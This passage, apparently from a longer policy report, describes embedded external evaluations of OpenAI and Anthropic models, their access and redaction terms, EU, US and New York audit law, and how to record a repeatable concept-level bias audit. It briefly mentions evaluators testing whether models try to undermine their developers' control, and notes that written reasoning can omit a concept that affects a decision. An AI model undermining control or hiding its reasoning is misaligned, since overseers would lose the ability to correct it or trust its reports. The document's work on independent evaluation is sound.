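Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often received a model only shortly before its release, when serious problems may already have occurred inside the company. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also let evaluators work on their premises.

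Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators can use internal tools. Such access could support a concept-level audit, but METR's purpose is broader. For example, its November report assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

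*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe where redactions mattered. Similar redactions could seriously weaken a concept-level audit, because a developer might well consider the layer, the direction and the training examples to be trade secrets. Readers would then see the result without being able to examine how it was measured.

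OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors, of which only Goodfire has the specific role of analysing model internals. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make models safer, but it gives the public less assurance than an independent verdict would.

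The other three assessors concentrate on behaviour, written reasoning and safeguards:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Their access includes selected checkpoints and training data.

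- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards successful answers. It can sample answers from checkpoints and read monitoring records.

- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to the models' unedited written reasoning, past transcripts and safety documents. The terms do not mention hidden states or weights.

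Written reasoning is valuable evidence, but as the loan experiments showed, it can leave out a concept that affects the decision.

Publication terms also differ. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. The principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

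OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Companies also controlled disclosure for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They shared their most capable internal models with METR, including the models' unedited reasoning, and then approved which non-public information the report could include.

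### What the law requires

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including closed ones. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate Union-wide risks, or to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention hidden states, but "other technical means" could reasonably include them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

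This power applies to the companies that develop general-purpose models. A bank that uses one to judge people's creditworthiness falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires the provider to examine the system's data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Article 86 entitles people seriously affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a bank has to check when each duty applies.

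Neither article prescribes a method. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in February 2025. The case involved a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a language model, that essentially means editing the input text, which needs no access to hidden states.

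American lenders have a more specific duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rejected applicants can obtain the principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary requires these reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. For credit scores, it allows various ways of selecting the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed.

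A concept bottleneck could supply such figures. In this invented example, larger contributions count against the applicant:

| Concept | This applicant | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Short employment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The notice would list debt as the first reason. But if the model had raised its debt estimate because she is a woman, as in the earlier example where gender added 0.6, her own debts would account for only 0.5 of the difference. Employment should then come first, and the notice would hide the influence of gender. A lender relying on these contributions would need evidence that each label is accurate.

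Some rules define a bias audit entirely by outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio could be 1 even if the model used gender in two ways that cancelled out.

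California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to measure concepts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its response to the law.

None of these laws requires an internal measurement. They generally allow one as supporting evidence, but a bank could not use a small internal gender reading to excuse unequal treatment in its decisions.

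### What another auditor needs to repeat the measurement

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeating a concept reading depends on details that are easy to leave out of a report. The right-hand column shows how a report could give these details, using the credit audit by Cyberey and colleagues as an example.

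| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release and any later training | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Test inputs | Every profile and the wording of the question | 1,000 loan profiles with gender "unknown" |
| Data behind the direction | Texts, labels and method of calculation | Gender-stereotyped sentences written by ChatGPT, weighted by the model's own gender scores |
| Layer | Where the auditor reads or edits, and how they chose it | Layer 25 of 32, chosen for the smallest error on separate sentences |
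| Strength | The scale, the range and the neutral point | Eleven strengths from −1 to 1 |
| Tolerance | The limit, who set it and when | One percentage point per unit, set by the bank before the test |
| Result and checks | Main result, text edits and other directions | Slope −5.11; stated gender −0.69; second direction −4.82 |
| Coverage | Share of the prediction that named concepts explain | No figure, because the model has no bottleneck |

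If the model has a bottleneck, the coverage entry should give the named share for the decision being audited, not a published average.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card includes the sentence pairs, the number of scenarios and the type of random control. But it identifies the autoencoder's layer only as the middle one and describes the strengths as tuned ad hoc, so even someone with access to the model would have to guess at part of the procedure.

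A developer that can't publish a direction could give it to a second assessor under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the direction and the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered either one. The second assessor could then confirm that both are the ones in the original report.

Two audits will rarely give identical numbers. If their slopes are *S*₁ and *S*₂, with standard errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ from independent samples, the auditor can calculate

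$$z = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}}.$$

Slopes of −5.1 and −4.2, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3, differ by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 standard errors of the difference. A gap that large could plausibly be chance, but one above about 2 would be a reason to look for a change in the procedure. The comparison is possible only while the audited version still exists, so the bank's contract should require the developer to keep it available for a second audit.
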